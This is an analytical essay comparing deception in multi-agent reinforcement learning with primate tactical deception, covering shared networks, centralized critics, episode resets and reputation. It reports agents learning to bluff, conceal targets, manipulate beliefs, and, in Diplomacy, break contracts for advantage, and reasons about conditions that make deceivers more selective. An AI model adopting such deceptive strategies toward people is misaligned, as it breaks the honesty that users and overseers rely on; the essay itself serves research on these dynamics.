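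Agents that share one network should be less versatile deceivers than primates, and also easier for an outsider to deceive. Lerer and Peysakhovich's cooperative players in Coins had trained only with partners that never took their coins, and had learned no defence. When they met selfish players, their average score fell from 68 to about −56. Similarly, a trick learned only against copies of one network may fail on anyone else, whereas a baboon has to deal with companions that differ in age, rank, temper and experience.

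### Nine hundred agents in a prisoner's dilemma

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) is the most detailed study of how sharing a network affects relations between self-interested agents. Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid whose opposite edges join. At every step, each agent chose to cooperate or defect and played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators got 1 each, and two defectors got 0 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 1 + *D* and the cooperator got −*D*. They varied *D*, which measures how harsh the dilemma is, from 0.10 to 0.40.

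All 900 agents shared one network, which estimated the value of each action from the agent's own last move and those of its neighbours. Agents usually chose the action with the higher estimate, and a "temperature" set how often they chose the other one. The temperature fell gradually over 95,000 training steps, and the researchers then measured cooperation over 5,000 steps without learning. They measured exploration by the average temperature in the first half of training, and ran each setting 30 times.

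Cooperation fell as exploration increased and as the dilemma became harsher. With *D* at 0.25, cooperation stayed fairly high until exploration reached about 0.2, then declined steadily. Larger populations of 1,600 and 2,500 agents showed the same pattern, as did networks of different sizes. The network's estimated values for cooperating and defecting also moved closer together, until they were nearly equal.

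Weng and Lee attribute the collapse in cooperation to the shared network. They argue that each agent's exploration disturbs its neighbours, and that a single network can't reconcile all these disturbances. To test this, they divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network, and looked for the harshest dilemma in which cooperation stayed above a set level. With a single network, that limit fell steadily as exploration increased, but with ten networks it fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered. Weng and Lee conclude that grouping eases the collapse. Adding the exploration level and the stage of training to what the agents observed kept cooperation stable as exploration rose.

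Different cooperation thresholds weaken the comparison between one network and ten. The groups cooperated far less overall, so Weng and Lee had to set the required level at 0.15 for them, compared with 0.55 for the single network. Agents choosing at random would cooperate half the time, so 0.55 is roughly where the single network stops doing better than chance, whereas agents at 0.15 nearly always defect. If exploration also made the group networks less able to tell the two actions apart, their choices would become more random. That alone would raise cooperation from such a low level, and it may fully explain the partial recovery.

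The low cooperation in the groups is easier to explain if sharing a network sometimes supports cooperation than if it destroys it. Suppose that *D* is 0.25 and every agent defects until the network's estimate for defecting drops below its old estimate for cooperating. All 900 agents then switch at about the same time and each gets 1, so cooperation looks very good, although an agent that switched alone would have got −0.25. If only one of ten random groups switches, about a tenth of each member's neighbours switch with it, and its average payoff is −0.13. Exploration would undermine cooperation in the single network, because it produces lone defectors, and a lone defector among cooperators gets 1.25. This explanation fits both the groups' low cooperation and the single network's decline, but Weng and Lee did not test it. Agents could also see their neighbours' last moves, so some of the cooperation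 may have been reciprocal.

Under either explanation, the agents did not behave like clones. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by *D* and raises its neighbour's by 1 + *D*, so under Hamilton's rule relatives should cooperate if their relatedness, *r*, is above *D*/(1 + *D*). At the harshest setting this threshold is 0.29, slightly more than the relatedness of half-siblings. Clones have an *r* of 1, so they would have cooperated at every setting, whatever the level of exploration.

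The study measures cooperation, not deception. The agents could not send signals, and each saw what its neighbours had actually done, so an agent that defected misled nobody. The results are relevant to deception only because agents that no longer give weight to their neighbours' outcomes also have one less reason not to lie to them.

Rescue the General did allow deception, and Aitchison and colleagues found that giving each role its own network changed little except that training took longer. This result agrees with the first row of the table, in which agents trained on their own rewards have the same incentive to lie whether or not they share weights. But their standard network already had a separate output for each role, and of these outputs, each agent's experience updated only the one for the role it was playing. The comparison was therefore between partial sharing and none, and they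 give no figures for it. There was also little deception for separate networks to change, since red did not learn to deceive without a bonus.

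## Critics that see what the agents cannot

Agents that share a network pool their experience during training. Many training methods also pool the agents' information by adding a second network, called a critic, that evaluates each agent's actions using facts the agent can't observe, such as what its rivals have seen. A young baboon, like other primates, learns from what happens to it, without a critic to evaluate its actions using what its rivals know.

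### How a critic trains an actor

In the fruit game, the update rule scaled each change to an agent's weights by the reward the agent had just received minus its recent average reward. Actor-critic methods replace the received reward with an estimate. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation. After each step, the training program compares that estimate with the sum of the reward received and the critic's estimate for the next step, then adjusts the critic to narrow the gap.

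Critics help most when rewards come late. The gorilla that built six nests to get near an infant gained nothing from the first five. Once a critic has learned that a fifth nest usually leads to the infant, its estimate of future reward rises as soon as the fifth nest is built, so the actor gets credit for the earlier steps before it reaches the infant.

An own-view critic receives only what its agent observes and does. A centralized critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, gave every agent a centralized critic of its own. In its basic form, the update for agent *i* is

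$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\,Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)$$

The critic outputs *Q*ᵢ, a single number that estimates agent *i*'s future reward. It takes as input the actions of all *N* agents and *x*, which contains their observations and sometimes parts of the game's state that no agent observes. Because each agent has a separate critic, the method works for rivals with opposed rewards as well as for teams.

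The policy π in this equation depends only on *o*ᵢ, the agent's own observation. Only the update uses the critic, so researchers discard the critic when training ends, and the agents can still withhold information from one another.

Primates also get some of the critic's extra information. A baboon that bluffs usually finds out whether its rival challenged it, but not what the rival had seen beforehand or what the rival would have done in another situation. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that Lowe and colleagues' algorithm has to compute what the other agents would do, so training one agent requires either the others' real policies or models that imitate them. Lowe and colleagues found that, in a cooperative game, models learned from the other agents' behaviour worked as well as the real policies.

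### The same incentive to bluff, with more noise

Lowe and colleagues expected a critic that receives everyone's actions to make the actor's updates less erratic, because it removes a source of uncertainty. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this intuition fails once the critics have learned accurate values. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to critics that receive the game's hidden state. Their starting point is the relation

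$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\mid h_i,a_i\,\big]$$

Here *h*ᵢ is everything agent *i* has observed and done so far, and the bold letters stand for the histories and actions of all the agents. The own-view critic's estimate, on the left, is the average of the centralized critic's estimates over everything the other agents might have seen and done. The actor's input is the same in all those cases, so its updates average over them anyway, and the expected update is the same with either critic.

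Suppose that a bluff gains an agent 1 if its rival believes it and loses 2 if the rival challenges, and that the rival challenges a quarter of the time. An accurate own-view critic values the bluff at 0.25 every time. A centralized critic that receives the rival's action values it at +1 in three cases out of four and at −2 in the fourth. Its values also average 0.25, but they have a variance of

$$0.75\times 1^2+0.25\times(-2)^2-0.25^2\approx 1.69$$

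On average, both critics push the agent equally hard towards bluffing. With either critic, bluffing stops being worthwhile when the rival challenges more than a third of the time.

The own-view critic averages out the noise earlier, during its own learning, rather than eliminating it. It would need about 100 bluffs to learn the value 0.25 with a standard error of 0.13. The centralized critic can learn its two values from a few bluffs, but the actor then has to do the averaging. An agent with no critic would face the same swings between +1 and −2.

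Lyu and colleagues proved their results for teams that share one reward. The averaging step doesn't rely on a shared reward, so the results should also hold for rival agents, each with a critic that estimates that agent's own reward, though neither paper proves this.

The noise can matter in practice. In a game called Dec-Tiger, two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Each time they listen, the pair loses 2 points and gets a signal that indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. The pair gains 20 points if both open the treasure door and loses 100 if they open different doors. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, agents with a centralized critic did worse than agents with own-view critics. The agents with a centralized critic gave up listening and both opened the same door at once, which avoided the 100-point penalty. Lyu and colleagues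 attribute this to unstable policies, which make it hard for two agents to act together at the right moment. Deception that depends on two partners' timing should be harder for the same reason.

A centralized critic also fails to help agents find a joint plan that goes badly wrong if only one of them attempts it. In the Climb Game, two agents get 11 if both choose the first of three actions and lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. With a partner that chooses at random, the first action earns about −6.3 on average. A centralized critic soon learns that 11 is available, but the actor's update still averages over what the partner does, so it pushes both agents away from the first action. In 50 runs with each kind of critic, the agents settled on a safe pair of actions worth 5. Two agents would have the same trouble discovering a joint deception of this kind.

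### Rivals that keep changing

Lyu and colleagues' proofs assume that the critics are accurate, which they seldom are while all the agents are still learning. Suppose the rival in the bluffing game starts challenging half the time, so that the bluff is now worth −0.5 on average. The own-view critic's estimate is still 0.25, and training keeps reinforcing the bluff until enough failures have lowered that estimate. The centralized critic's values of +1 and −2 are still correct and only their frequencies have changed, so the updates average −0.5 immediately.

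To an agent that ignores what others do, the rules of the environment seem to change whenever another agent learns. A critic that receives every agent's actions has a stable problem to learn, which was one of Lowe and colleagues' main reasons for using centralized critics. The advantage is smaller in long games, where an action's value also depends on what rivals will do later, so the critic's estimates still go out of date as those rivals learn.

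*NashDreamer* (2026) reports a related result for world models, networks that learn to predict what will happen in a game. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where payoffs doubled whenever somebody played paper, a model that received both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly. A model that received only one player's actions became less accurate during training than it had been at the start. According to the paper, a strong opponent will deliberately exploit such a model's blind spots.

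In an arms race between liars and victims, centralized critics should help both sides adapt to each other. A liar would learn sooner that a gullible rival is worth deceiving, and would give up sooner once the rival became wary.

Centralized critics may also help agents develop the honest signals that deception relies on. Lowe and colleagues tested a speaker that knew which of three coloured landmarks a listener should go to. The listener could see the landmarks but didn't know which was correct. If the speaker named the right colour but the listener went the wrong way, the speaker still lost reward. With own-view critics, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks, and it reached the right one in 32.0% of episodes, compared with 84.0% with centralized critics. Neither agent had a reason to lie in this game, but training that makes communication easier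 to learn should make lying possible in more games.

Lyu and colleagues found that the two kinds of critic usually performed about equally well across a wider range of cooperative tasks. They describe the choice as a trade-off, because centralized critics tend to estimate values more accurately, while own-view critics give steadier updates.

### A critic that knows the present but not the past

Some centralized critics receive the full current state of the game but not the agents' histories. Lyu and colleagues proved that when the agents observe only part of the state, such a critic can bias their updates, so that on average the updates push the agents in the wrong direction. This can happen even though the state includes everything the agents are trying to work out.

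In Dec-Tiger, a state-only critic gives listening the same value whether the tiger is on the left or the right, because the problem is symmetric. Lyu and colleagues worked out the values for agents that listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. At the start, listening is worth −16.175 to these agents, but the state-only critic gives −18.175 because its input doesn't include how many times they have already listened. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, listening again and then opening the right-hand door is worth about 18. (Lyu and colleagues give 19.93, which leaves out the cost of listening again.) The critic still gives −18.175, because its input doesn't reflect how much more the agents know than they did at the start. Amato concludes that agents trained this way would just open a door and hope it was the safe one.

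Lyu and colleagues did not study deception, but their theorem suggests that a state-only critic would miss when deception works, because that depends on what the victim has already seen. Suppose A hides food behind one of two rocks, and B watches in half of the episodes. A notices whether B is watching. When B later comes looking for the food, A can walk towards the wrong rock to lead B away. A gains 1 if B didn't see the food being hidden, but if B did, the trick fails and A loses 1. The animals and the food are in the same places in both cases. A critic that receives the histories values the trick at +1 when B is ignorant and −1 when B is not, so A learns to try it only on an ignorant B. A critic that receives only the current positions can't distinguish the two cases, so it values the trick at their average, 0, and A gets no guidance about when to deceive.

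The same critic would also make B easier to fool. B might be able to protect itself by looking behind the rock before following A, but a critic whose input includes the food's location assigns no value to looking. State-only critics should therefore make deceivers less selective and victims less careful. This is an inference from the theorem, and it's hard to say whether the two effects together would make deception more or less common.

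Designers can avoid the bias by giving the critic both the state and the histories, as Lyu and colleagues proved. In theory this critic produces the noisiest updates, but it often did best in their experiments. Designers could also expand the state to include a record of what each agent has seen. Lyu and colleagues found that state-only critics do little damage on many popular benchmarks, because agents in those games can observe almost everything that matters. Such games also leave little room for deception, so good results on them should give deception researchers little reassurance.

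### Hiding a target

Lowe and colleagues also tested centralized critics in a task called physical deception. In the smaller version, two cooperating agents and one adversary move about a flat space with two landmarks. Only the cooperating agents know which landmark is the target. They gain reward when either of them is close to it and lose reward when the adversary is. The adversary gains reward for being close to the target, so it tries to infer the target from where the agents go. The agents' best plan is to stand one at each landmark.

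The researchers trained each side with either centralized or own-view critics. When the agents had own-view critics, one typically went straight for the target, followed by the adversary, while the other wandered off. Agents with centralized critics learned to split up. Google's *maddpg replication* (2018) repeated the experiment with several 60,000-episode runs of each pairing. The percentages show how often at least one agent, or the adversary, got close to the target.

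| Agents' critics | Adversary's critic | Agents, Lowe and colleagues | Adversary, Lowe and colleagues | Agents, Google | Adversary, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | Centralized | 94.4% | 39.2% | 94.7% | 34.0% |
| Centralized | Own-view | 92.2% | 16.4% | 94.8% | 31.9% |
| Own-view | Centralized | 68.9% | 59.0% | 44.6% | 34.0% |
| Own-view | Own-view | 74.7% | 38.6% | 52.5% | 35.6% |

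Lowe and colleagues say that agents with centralized critics deceived the adversary about 94% of the time by covering both landmarks. But that figure is the share of episodes in which an agent was close to the target, so it doesn't measure deception. Two agents that both walked straight to the target would score just as well while revealing it to the adversary.

The adversary's success rate is a better guide. In the original experiment, centralized critics made each side better against a given opponent. When the adversary had a centralized critic, giving the agents centralized critics too reduced the adversary's success rate from 59.0% to 39.2%. But the adversary did about equally well when both sides had centralized critics (39.2%) and when neither did (38.6%). In a version with four agents and four landmarks, the adversary succeeded 28.3% of the time when both sides had centralized critics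 and 35.8% when neither did, so the agents did somewhat better when both sides had them.

Google's results give less support to the idea that centralized critics improve deception. The critics greatly improved the agents' success at reaching the target, but the adversary's success stayed between 32% and 36% in every pairing. However, the replication defined "close" as a distance of 0.4 because this gave results that resembled the original ones. The code for the third pairing also seems to include a run from the second by mistake, which probably makes the agents' 44.6% success rate too high.

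An adversary that chose a landmark at random would reach the target half the time, but rates below 50% don't necessarily mean that the agents actively misled it. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025), which uses the same task, defines the adversary's penalty as its distance from the target. If the adversary can't tell which landmark is the target, every point on the straight line between the two has the same expected penalty, so it gains nothing by going all the way to either. A simpler explanation for the low rates is therefore that the agents only concealed the target, as theory predicts when interests are opposed.

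Another of Lowe and colleagues' tasks shows a clearer effect on concealment. One agent, Alice, sends a message to another, Bob, while a third, Eve, listens in. Alice and Bob share a random key and lose reward if Eve reconstructs the message. There are two possible messages, so Eve would be right half the time by guessing. She was right 67.6% of the time when all three agents had own-view critics and 52.1% when all three had centralized critics, so Alice and Bob gained more from centralized critics than Eve did. Alice and Bob have to agree on a code, so this may be another case where centralized critics help agents learn to communicate.

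These gains most likely came from the agents learning more effectively while their opponents were changing. They didn't come from a change in incentives, because the rewards were the same with both kinds of critic. Lyu and colleagues' proof doesn't quite cover the algorithm, whose actors output one definite action instead of probabilities and follow the slope of the critic's estimate as that action changes. The policies in these experiments responded only to current observations, so the experiments couldn't test whether a critic helps an agent take account of what its victim saw earlier.

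Rescue the General offers less evidence than it first appears to. Aitchison and colleagues tried a value estimate based on all the players' observations and found no significant difference, but they compared only the value estimates and did not test whether the better-informed one made red more deceptive.

### Lessons in what others believe

A critic gives an actor only a score. If A's feint fails because B had already seen the fruit, a centralized critic can return a low value, but A can't tell from that value that B's knowledge was the reason. Some researchers give deceivers far more direct help by training them on what other agents actually believe.

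Aitchison and colleagues' deception bonus depends on how an observer would interpret red's actions, so they trained a separate module to estimate what the other players believed. During training, they corrected its estimates using the other players' true roles and actual predictions about one another. They discarded the module afterwards. It treated the other players as if they updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and it went no deeper than what one agent believes about another agent's beliefs.

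A baboon is never told what another animal predicts. It can see where a pursuer is looking and what the pursuer does next, but it has to infer the rest or do without it. Training on other agents' real predictions removes most of this difficulty, which is one of the main reasons primates needed larger brains, according to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. Deception that appears after such training is therefore poor evidence that social competition alone would have produced the skill.

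*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes further by rewarding agents for correctly predicting one another's beliefs. Its preliminary results suggest this may improve both coordination and deception. The reward makes understanding a rival worthwhile even before the agent has a use for the knowledge, though it doesn't favour false beliefs over true ones. Evolution might have given primates a similar curiosity about their companions, but it would have had to do so without access to the companions' actual beliefs.

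An agent can know what others believe and still use that knowledge badly. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) compared agents trained with the kind of bonus Aitchison and colleagues used with agents trained by an ordinary learning algorithm without a bonus. In Avalon, a game of hidden roles, agents with the bonus won 24.3% of the time and agents without it won 34.3%. In Rescue the General the figures were 4.7% and 10.1%, but this result is weaker because policies trained by both methods collapsed during training. The paper's explanation is that an agent trying to look innocent at every step becomes unnaturally cautious, and observers notice. A baboon that wants to mislead a rival once doesn't have this problem, because it behaves normally the rest of the time.

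### Whether the critic changes the payoff

The reward for deception is the same whichever critic trains the agents. In the fruit game, A gains from a feint only if B follows more than 60% of the time. An unbiased critic affects how quickly A discovers this and how quickly B responds. A state-only critic can do more lasting harm, because the agents may settle on different behaviour if its estimates of their actions' value stay wrong. A bonus for manipulating beliefs, unlike a critic, adds to the deceiver's reward.

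If a designer gives the agents centralized critics and no such bonus, the agents will probably learn to conceal things and to signal somewhat more easily, and therefore to deceive more easily. The increase should be largest when partners need to coordinate, provided that a failed attempt doesn't lose too much reward. It should be smallest when the victims have centralized critics too, which is the usual arrangement. In the two-landmark task, the adversary was about as successful when both sides had centralized critics as when neither did.

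## Episodes that reset and agents without reputations

During training, agents lose much of what they learn about one another at the end of every episode, because the reset erases everything except their weights. A baboon that cheats a companion, by contrast, may have to live with that companion and any witnesses for years.

### What a reset erases and what the weights keep

Suppose an agent promises another agent half of its food and then keeps all of it. If the victim's network has some form of short-term memory, the victim can refuse to help the cheat later in the same episode. When the episode ends, that memory is erased, along with any debts, alliances and ranks the episode produced. But training still adjusts the victim's policy to the average result across episodes, so if broken promises lower its reward in many of them, the policy becomes less responsive to promises from anyone.

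This loss hardly matters in the fruit game, where A and B always play each other, so when B learns how often agents feint, it learns how often A does. In a larger population with random partners and no lasting marks of identity, the weights can record only how often agents in general lie, and in what situations. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish anonymous "collective living", where only who is nearby matters, from social relationships, where the other individual's identity matters. They associate Machiavellian selection with social relationships, but list multi-agent models of social dilemmas under collective living.

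*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) illustrates what the weights retain, using a game in which six players had to choose partners and row in pairs across a river to some apples. Paddling worked well if both partners did it. A player could also flail, which was slow and took 0.5 points from a partner that was paddling. Every player was either purple or teal and wore an identifying badge, but the badges changed every episode. Each learning agent trained among 20 players with fixed habits, half of them paddlers. In some of these communities, most purple players paddled and most teal players flailed, or the reverse. The researchers then tested the agent among unfamiliar players whose colour was unrelated to how they rowed.

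Agents from communities where colour had predicted rowing kept choosing partners by colour. On an index of this bias, random choices score close to zero, agents that choose only by colour score at least 28, and agents that choose only by behaviour score −28 or lower. Averaged over all the communities, agents without short-term memory scored 8.7 in the first of eight races and 13.2 in the last. Agents with memory went from 6.8 to 4.6, so memory helped a little. Eight races gave an agent time to try all five partners, but even the agents with memory did not reliably end up with paddlers.

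If trained agents judge strangers by their group's reputation, a liar can benefit from belonging to a mostly honest group, and an honest agent from a distrusted group gains little from its honesty. Monkeys have better information because they know their companions individually. By watching them deal with others, a monkey can learn who would win a fight and who would support whom.

### Rank can survive a reset

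Weights can also store knowledge about individuals if agents keep the same identities across episodes. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 populations of six agents on the game of Chicken. Each episode was a single round between randomly paired agents, and each agent chose to be aggressive or to yield. Aggression gave the best result against an opponent that yielded, but the worst result for both agents if both were aggressive. An agent observed only its opponent's number. That number never changed, and every agent had its own network, so different agents could develop different habits.

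The populations settled into pecking orders, in which each agent was aggressive towards some opponents and yielded to others. There were 248 different orders, so an agent's rank was essentially an accident of its population's history. When the researchers replaced some of the opponents' numbers with random ones, the relationships weakened. The orders could also outlast most of their members. When they put two experienced agents among four untrained ones, the untrained agents reproduced the old order among themselves with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

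These agents had no signals to lie with, but the same mechanism could presumably store a reputation for lying. It would do so slowly, because the agents played 512 episodes between updates and each met any given opponent about 100 times before its behaviour could change. A primate that learns a new tactic within a few trials can turn against a cheat much faster.

### Monkeys that hide food

Some punishments come too quickly for a reset to prevent them. The biologist Marc Hauser explains in Discover magazine that he studied rhesus monkeys on Cayo Santiago, an island near Puerto Rico, to learn whether they would punish a companion for breaking a social convention. Rhesus monkeys that find food often call, and others then approach.

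Hauser and the ethologist Peter Marler published the results in 1993 in *Food-associated calls in rhesus macaques (Macaca-mulatta)*. Finders that called attracted more companions than silent ones, but the silent finders suffered significantly more aggression, and silent females ate less than females that called. High rank didn't seem to protect a silent finder. Hauser and Marler concluded that the monkeys apparently punish finders they catch with unannounced food.

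The rhesus monkeys may have attacked silent finders because nobody had claimed the food, rather than to punish them for hiding it. A food call may also signal that the caller owns the food and will defend it. White-faced capuchins, for example, face less aggression from higher-ranking animals if they call when one approaches. Under either explanation, a rhesus monkey that stayed silent about food ran an immediate risk of attack.

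Training could reproduce this punishment even with resets. If an episode lasts long enough for other agents to find the silent one and attack it, the attack lowers its reward for that episode, and ordinary reinforcement learning will discourage concealment. A reset removes only the consequences that would come after the episode, such as a companion's refusal to help in a fight the following month.

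### Cheats that hide their cheating

Later consequences matter most where animals practise conditional cooperation, which means helping only those who have helped or who seem likely to help. McNally and Jackson modelled how deception could evolve among such animals. Pairs of individuals meet repeatedly, and each can give its partner a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to itself. The model has three types of individual:

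- Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators.
- Open defectors never help and don't hide it.
- Tactical deceivers never help either, but they pay a cost *d* to hide this, for instance by cheating only when nobody is watching or by lying about what they did.

Conditional cooperators make two kinds of mistake. They help known defectors in a share *s* of encounters, and they fail to recognise a deceiver with probability *q*. A deceiver therefore gets help in a share *s* + *q*(1 − *s*) of its encounters with cooperators, which is the same as *q* + *s* − *qs*. If *x* stands for each type's share of the population, the average payoffs per round are

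$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_{\text{cooperator}} &= (b-c)\,x_C - c\,(q+s-qs)\,x_T - c\,s\,x_D\\
\pi_{\text{deceiver}} &= b\,(q+s-qs)\,x_C - d\\
\pi_{\text{defector}} &= b\,s\,x_C
\end{aligned}$$

where *C* marks the cooperators, *T* the tactical deceivers and *D* the open defectors. In a population made up almost entirely of cooperators, a rare deceiver does better than they do if

$$b\,(q+s-qs)-d > b-c$$

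Suppose *b* is 1.5, *c* is 0.5, *s* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.1. Cooperators earn 1 among themselves. If they miss 80% of deceivers, a deceiver gets help 84% of the time and earns 1.16, so deceivers spread. If they miss only half, a deceiver earns 0.8 and deception dies out.

Once deceivers have replaced the cooperators, they have nobody left to deceive, but their disguise still lowers their payoff to −0.1. An open defector earns 0, so open defectors take over, and no cooperation remains. Deceivers therefore appear only briefly as long as *q* stays constant.

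Deceivers can persist if deception works less well as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson expect this because cooperators would learn to spot it. In the simplest version, *q* equals one minus the deceivers' share of the population. With the same values of *b*, *c*, *s* and *d*, the population then settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. Both earn 0.35, and an open defector would earn only 0.15. If deceivers rise above half, cooperators recognise them more often, and the deceivers' payoff falls below the cooperators'. McNally and Jackson found that deceivers are more common when deceiving reduces their payoff only slightly, but that if they become too common, open defectors can displace them.

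### Without records there is no reason to fake one

A deceiver and an open defector both refuse to help, so the difference between their payoffs is what the disguise is worth:

$$\pi_{\text{deceiver}}-\pi_{\text{defector}} = b\,q\,(1-s)\,x_C-d$$

As cooperators become worse at refusing known defectors, *s* rises and the disguise loses its value. The table shows this for a population made up almost entirely of cooperators, with *b* = 1.5, *q* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1.

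| *s* | Open defector earns | Deceiver earns | Value of the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.37 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.40 | −0.10 |

If cooperators help everyone regardless of past conduct, hiding that conduct wastes effort. Deception may disappear well before cooperators become that indiscriminate. With *c* at 0.5, cooperators earn 1, so open defectors do better than them once *s* exceeds two-thirds. The cooperators then disappear, and the deceivers have no one left to exploit. McNally and Jackson restrict their model to values of *s* below this limit.

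McNally and Jackson did not write about machine training, so applying their model to it is an inference. Suppose a conditional cooperator helps a stranger once and refuses after the first betrayal. If two agents meet *n* times in an episode, an open defector gets help in one encounter out of *n*, so *s* is 1/*n*. With one encounter per episode, *s* is 1 and there is no reason to fake a record. Faking one also gains nothing if the cooperator refuses to help strangers at all. But with two encounters *s* falls to 0.5, and faking a record is worthwhile if it works as well as in the table. Resets should therefore suppress this kind of deception strongly in very short episodes and much less in long ones where the same agents keep meeting.

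### Deception in 24 primate species

If conditional cooperation rewards deception, primates that cooperate in more ways should deceive more often. McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 species: 3 prosimians (the group that includes lemurs), 17 monkeys and 4 apes. They scored each species from 0 to 3, one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to raise others' young. Their deception data came from Byrne and Whiten's collection of records, with later reports added. They accounted for how closely the species were related, how much research each had received, and the size of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) relative to the rest of the brain.

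In free-ranging animals, the deception rate plus one was about 2.6 times as high for each additional form of cooperation (coefficient 0.96 on a log scale, *p* = 0.010). With captive animals included, the coefficient was 0.72 (*p* = 0.005). Relative neocortex size, which earlier work had linked to deception, had no significant effect in either analysis.

The data are much weaker than the *p*-values suggest. Almost all the deception records are anecdotes, which depend on what observers noticed and thought worth reporting. The cooperation scores are also crude, because a species that shares food once a year gets the same point as one that shares it daily. McNally and Jackson call the result initial support for their hypothesis rather than an authoritative test.

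The result also doesn't isolate the mechanism in the model, because the records cover every kind of tactical deception, including false alarms over food. Cooperative primates may hide their cheating more often, as the model predicts, or they may deceive more often in other ways.

### Lies about the world

Resets should make it less useful for an agent to lie about its own record, such as by pretending to have shared food, because such a lie helps only if others act on records. Lies about the world, such as where the food is, work just as well on strangers, and resets should make them easier to repeat in the next episode because the victims forget.

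In the fruit game, a grudge can make lying unprofitable. Take the version where A can signal freely, and suppose that half of the fruit is too heavy for one agent. If B trusts A, a lie about a light fruit raises A's reward from 0.5 to 1. B discovers the lie when it reaches an empty bush. If B then ignores A's signals and chooses bushes at random, it misses half of the heavy fruit, and A's average reward per fruit is 0.625, compared with 0.75 for an honest A that B trusts. A gains 0.5 from the lie and loses 0.125 in each later encounter without trust, so the lie is unprofitable if the grudge lasts for more than four encounters. If the episode ends after one fruit and B can't recognise A in the next, B can't hold a grudge, so A loses nothing by lying.

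It is less clear that wild primates hold such grudges. The primatologist Brandon Wheeler put pieces of banana on platforms for tufted capuchins and recorded false predator alarms at ten times the natural rate, according to the magazine The Scientist. Subordinate monkeys gave nearly all of them, and 40% of the calls made at least one nearby monkey flee. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt set out to test whether listeners that ignore false alarms hear a difference in the sound or discount any alarm given during a contest over food. A listener that discounts every alarm during these contests doesn't need to remember who lied before. Trained agents could learn the same rule and would keep it after an episode resets.

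*Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) reports deceptive alarms in a free-ranging band, mostly from adult females. The other monkeys responded to alarms more often when competition was high, and the study found no direct evidence of defences against deception. If primates rarely punish individual callers for false alarms, resets remove less of a deterrent than the fruit game suggests. The rhesus monkeys that hid food did face consequences, but these were immediate, so a reset would leave them in place.

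### Giving agents a reputation to protect

Several experiments have restored the reputations that resets and anonymity take away. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) compared people with learning agents in Cleanup, the game in which apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean. The 120 people played in groups of five, with and without a display that identified the players and showed how much each had recently cleaned. They cleaned significantly more, and earned more, with the display. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the work in more detail.

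The agents showed the same difference, but only because the researchers had given them a concern for reputation. Each agent had its own network, and its reward included the term

$$-\alpha\max(\bar c-c_i,\,0)-\beta\max(c_i-\bar c,\,0)$$

where *c*ᵢ is how much the agent has cleaned and the barred *c* is the group's average. The researchers set α to about 2.7 and β to about 0.18, so an agent lost roughly 15 times as much for cleaning one unit less than average as for cleaning one unit more. In the anonymous condition, the program corrupted the information about contributions.

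Hughes and colleagues gave the agents a motive based on competitive altruism, the idea that individuals try to appear more generous than their peers because this may bring benefits later. The agents therefore did not have to discover those benefits. The experiment shows that agents already concerned with reputation cooperate more when others can identify them. It does not show that making agents identifiable would create that concern.

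In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and Yao (2025) let agents decide who deserved a good reputation. Each agent learned one policy for cooperating or defecting and another for rating its neighbours, and the ratings affected the neighbours' rewards. Cooperation became stronger and more stable, partly because cooperators formed clusters. The agents learned to judge one another without a fixed social norm, but the researchers built in the link between ratings and rewards.

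### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. They negotiate before each round and then all move at once, and their agreements aren't binding. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, took agents trained to play without communication and let them make contracts about their next moves. Agents that negotiated and kept their contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate. But agents that broke contracts whenever doing so looked advantageous won two to three times as often as the agents that kept them.

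The researchers tried two defences. Some agents refused to negotiate with a contract-breaker for the rest of the game. Others, called sanctioning agents, began choosing moves to maximise their own chance of winning minus the contract-breaker's. When sanctioning agents outnumbered the contract-breakers, they won more often than the contract-breakers.

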